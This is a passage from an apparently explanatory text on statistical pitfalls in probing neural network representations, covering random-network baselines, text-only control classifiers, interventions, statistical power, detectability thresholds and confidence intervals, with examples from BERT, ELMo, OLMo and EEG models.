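*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such experiments, each with 100 random networks. In the first, probes used each layer of the trained BERT to predict whether 1,000 film-review sentences were positive or negative. The probes were much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than probes on the random networks at any layer, though the trained model's advantage grew towards the later layers.

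In the second experiment, probes predicted parts of speech in 500 sentences, and only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. The researchers caution that this does not mean the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the *embeddings*, the vectors that represent words or word pieces before the first layer, and it remains after a pass through random layers. Even random embeddings give each word its own vector, so a probe can learn the usual part of speech of every common word.

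The third experiment used place names and their latitude and longitude. The researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160M, a small language model, and randomized only the later layers. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after the random layers. The trained model's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

Those 25 standard deviations measure the gap relative to the variation among random networks, not its absolute size. If the random networks' $R^2$ had a standard deviation of 0.003, for example, the gap would be 0.075. The comparison also cannot show how much of the 0.45 came from training, because every version used the same trained embeddings.

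Probes can score similarly on trained and random networks for different reasons. Hewitt and Liang found that a linear probe for parts of speech was 96.6% accurate on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% accurate on an untrained network that used ELMo's word vectors. The probe's selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo's layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, which suggests that it relied less on recognizing individual words when applied to ELMo's layer. The accuracies alone would suggest that the layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang also cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained networks clearly beat untrained ones once the probes had fewer training examples.

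Training can also make a representation worse for a particular label. Zare compared pretrained and random versions of REVE, a network for brain recordings. For seizures, the pretrained version had an AUC of 0.793 and the random one 0.691. The random version did better at sorting people in the Korean data into healthy, mild cognitive impairment and dementia groups, at 0.667 compared with 0.570.

In the running example, the same random networks can be used for all 100 labels, because each network needs to process the 200 inputs only once. Correction still requires many networks if the researcher calculates each p-value separately. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099, and a Bonferroni correction over 12 layers would require at least 239 networks for a single label.

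### A probe on the input

The network computes the representation $h$ from the input $x$, so the representation cannot contain information about the label that the input lacks. For a deterministic network,

$$I(y; h) \le I(y; x)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Training can, however, lead a network to rearrange the information so that a linear probe can use it. Comparing the probe with a similar one on the raw input, or on simple features of the input, tests whether this has happened for a given label.

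Comparison with a text-only classifier changed the interpretation of the main result in the study by Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad. Probes on the activations of five language models distinguished knowledge subjects from reasoning subjects with a macro-F1 of 0.78 to 0.81 (p ≤ 0.0042). But a classifier that used only short character sequences from the prompts reached 0.768 (p = 0.0008). When both methods used 64 components, the text classifier scored 0.755, and the activations' advantage of 0.017 to 0.070 was not significant in any model.

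The raw results are still valid evidence of an association, but they don't show that the models have an internal signal for reasoning beyond the topic and wording of the questions.

The p-values for the advantage are only approximate. After each regrouping of the subjects, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad refitted both classifiers and recalculated the difference between them. This gives an exact test of the hypothesis that neither text nor activations are associated with the label, but the text classifier's results had already ruled that out. The hypothesis of interest is that text predicts the label and activations add nothing. If that were true, the difference might not vary by the same amount as it does across the regroupings. Scores near chance, like those after regrouping, usually vary more than high ones, so the test is probably too cautious.

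Braun describes a larger problem of this kind in tests of whether a text was in a language model's training data. In several common benchmarks, the texts inside and outside the training data come from different periods. Das and colleagues showed that a classifier could separate them well without access to the model. Liu and colleagues' activation probe had an AUC of 69.8% on one such benchmark, but only 54.0% and 51.9% when both sets of texts came from the same dataset. The models and the amount of repetition in training also differed, so dates may not explain the whole drop.

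For medical recordings, the comparison can use established measurements. In the Korean data, Zare's handcrafted features, such as the power of the signal in each frequency band, had an AUC of 0.734, while the five pretrained networks had AUCs between 0.527 and 0.677. All five networks could be significantly better than chance in a permutation test, and a hospital would still have no reason to prefer them to the handcrafted features.

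### Whether the network uses the information

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the network's output. To test for an effect, a researcher has to intervene, for example by removing the direction that the probe uses and checking whether the output changes.

Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a minimal network in which two internal units, A and B, both copy a yes-or-no input. The output is "yes" if either unit is on. A probe on A predicts the input perfectly. Switching A off doesn't change the output, because B still produces the right one, so a researcher might conclude that the network ignores A. But switching A on when the input is "no" changes the output to "yes", which shows that A can affect it. Large networks can have similar redundancy, and researchers rarely know in advance which interventions will reveal it.

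### The score needed for significance

A non-significant result may mean that the association is absent or that the test had too little power to detect it. For AUC, a researcher can estimate which associations the test could have detected. Hai and Li start from the formula for the null standard deviation $\sigma_0$, which is exact when the scoring rule and held-out inputs are fixed. With 200 held-out inputs in two equal classes, $\sigma_0$ is 0.041. A single one-sided test at the 0.05 level requires an observed AUC of $0.5 + 1.645 \times 0.041$, or about 0.567. With Bonferroni correction for 100 tests, each test requires $0.5 + 3.29 \times 0.041$, or about 0.635. The table shows the approximate power for different true AUCs.

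| True AUC | Power, single test | Power, one of 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 34% | 2% |
| 0.60 | 79% | 20% |
| 0.65 | 98% | 65% |
| 0.70 | over 99% | 95% |

The 100-label study will usually miss a label with a true AUC of 0.60. If ten labels have this AUC, the researcher can expect to find two of them. The researcher should not conclude that the other eight are absent from the representation.

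Cross-validated scores vary more than the formula predicts, and with the more realistic standard deviation of 0.049, the two thresholds rise to about 0.581 and 0.661. Rare labels also need higher scores to reach significance. If only ten of the 200 people have a diagnosis, the formula gives thresholds of 0.654 and 0.809. A list of significant diagnoses may therefore contain mostly common ones even if the representation encodes rare ones equally well.

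### When few inputs carry the signal

Power also depends on how many inputs contain evidence of the label. Hai and Li study this for demographic information in text. In their model, a share $\alpha$ of the sentences mention a group, for instance with "he" or "she". The representations of these sentences form two clusters, whose centers are $s$ within-cluster standard deviations apart. The remaining sentences are neutral, and their representations lie midway between the clusters and are unrelated to the label.

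The AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative case. In a share $(1-\alpha)^2$ of these pairs, neither sentence is marked, so the probe can only guess. In a share $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$, one sentence is marked, and the best probe ranks the pair correctly with probability $P_1 = \Phi(s/\sqrt{8})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the remaining pairs both are marked, and the probability rises to $P_2 = \Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$. The highest possible AUC is therefore

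$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\alpha)^2 + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,P_1 + \alpha^2 P_2$$

A test at level $\delta$ has power $1-\gamma$ only if this AUC exceeds 0.5 by about $(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})\,\sigma_0$, where the $z$ values are normal quantiles. For weak signals and $n$ held-out inputs in equal classes, the smallest share of marked sentences that meets this condition is

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

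This is Hai and Li's *detectability threshold*. Halving the share of marked sentences quadruples the number of inputs needed. The table gives the share needed for 80% power with 200 inputs, calculated from the full AUC formula.

| Separation $s$ | Share needed, single test | Share needed, one of 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | Not achievable |
| 1 | 38% | 64% |
| 2 | 20% | 35% |
| Very large | 11% | 19% |

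The last row shows that a perfectly clear signal can go undetected if it is present in too few inputs. Hai and Li found the same pattern in real models. When every sentence mentioned a group, the AUC rounded to 1.000 for all six models and all four attributes. When 30% of 300 sentences did, the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The models were the same, so the lower AUC does not mean they encode less demographic information.

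The threshold assumes the best possible probe. In simulations, probes fitted to limited data needed a share about 2 to 2.5 times as large for 50% power as the formula gives. More flexible probes did not help much. A small neural network beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 AUC in only four of 72 settings on real models, and switching to it reduced the number of significant detections from 69 to 53.

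Even neutral sentences can carry information about gender. Hai and Li trained a gender probe only on marked sentences, and it could tell stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations in neutral ones, with AUCs of 0.69 to 0.87. In text where such stereotypes correlate with the label, counting explicit mentions understates the signal.

Hai and Li recommend that researchers describe a non-significant result below the threshold as underpowered, not as evidence that a model is unbiased. This calculation guards against overinterpreting negative results, as control tasks do for positive ones.

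### Adding a known signal

Power formulas rarely cover a whole analysis that includes adjustment, dimensionality reduction and a choice of layer. A more direct way to measure power is to add an artificial signal of known strength to the representations and count how often the analysis detects it.

Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad did this at one fixed site in OLMo. They divided the 16 subjects into two arbitrary groups and shifted the groups' activations apart along a random direction. They then ran the version of their analysis that removes whatever a linear formula can predict from the prompt text. They tested ten directions at each shift strength, with a significance cut-off of 0.01. The second column shows how accurate a classifier would be if it knew the direction in advance and the activations along it were normally distributed.

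| Shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy with known direction | Average macro-F1 of the probe | Directions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 0.475 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | 69% | 0.483 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 84% | 0.513 | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.724 | 5 of 10 |

The analysis missed signals that would be obvious to someone who already knew which direction to check. One likely reason is that the probe had to find the direction from only 16 subjects, which also differ in many other ways. The text adjustment may also have removed part of the signal, because a prompt's wording is a good predictor of its subject and therefore of its group.

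In a second check, the researchers added an artificial site to the real ones and ran the full comparison with prompt text, including the choice of site. Even with a shift of 4, the analysis never selected the artificial site or detected the signal. The non-significant advantage over prompt text is therefore weak evidence that the activations add nothing, and Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad say that moderate effects remain possible.

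Testing ten directions gives only a rough estimate of power. If none is detected, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 26%, and if five are detected, it could be anywhere from 19% to 81%. Power also depends on the kind of signal. A shift along a leading principal component would be easier to detect than one along a random direction, and a natural signal may resemble either.

Researchers can also check a test's sensitivity on real cases where the answer is known. Braun applied a contamination test to language models that other researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. In simulations, the test had 80% power to detect a difference of one to two accuracy points between layers, but it gave no significant result on these models at either of the two levels of repetition tried. Since the models were certainly contaminated, either contamination leaves no trace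 that a linear probe can use or the test is less sensitive on real models than in simulations. Either way, a non-significant result from this test is not good evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

### Effect sizes and confidence intervals

A p-value depends on both the strength of an association and the amount of data. With 20,000 held-out inputs split evenly between two classes, an AUC of 0.507 is significant at the 0.05 level, though it is useless for almost any practical purpose. After correction, the p-value also depends on the number of other tests, so adding unrelated labels can change the adjusted p-value for a diagnosis without changing its AUC.

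A *confidence interval* shows which effect sizes are compatible with the data. For an AUC of 0.61 with 100 people in each class and a fixed scoring rule, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.69. The association could be anywhere from barely above chance to moderately strong, and a p-value alone would not show that range.

Intervals are especially informative for non-significant results. On the seizure data, REVE's AUC was 5.4 percentage points higher than a handcrafted-feature classifier's, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 11.2 points. The interval includes zero, but most of it favors REVE, so "no significant difference" would be a poor summary.

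A researcher who wants to claim that an association is negligible should decide in advance what size would matter and show that the confidence interval excludes it. An AUC of 0.54 from 200 held-out inputs is not significant, but its interval extends to about 0.62. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take about 3,200 held-out inputs.

Readers also need the effect sizes of labels that were not significant after correction. If the Bonferroni threshold is an AUC of 0.635, a label with an AUC of 0.64 is significant and one with 0.63 is not, but this does not show that the representation encodes the first label better.

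Reporting only the significant labels also exaggerates how well the representation predicts them. A label with a true AUC of 0.58 passes the Bonferroni threshold in about 9% of studies, and in those studies its average observed AUC is about 0.65. An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this selection, so the researcher needs new data for an unbiased estimate.
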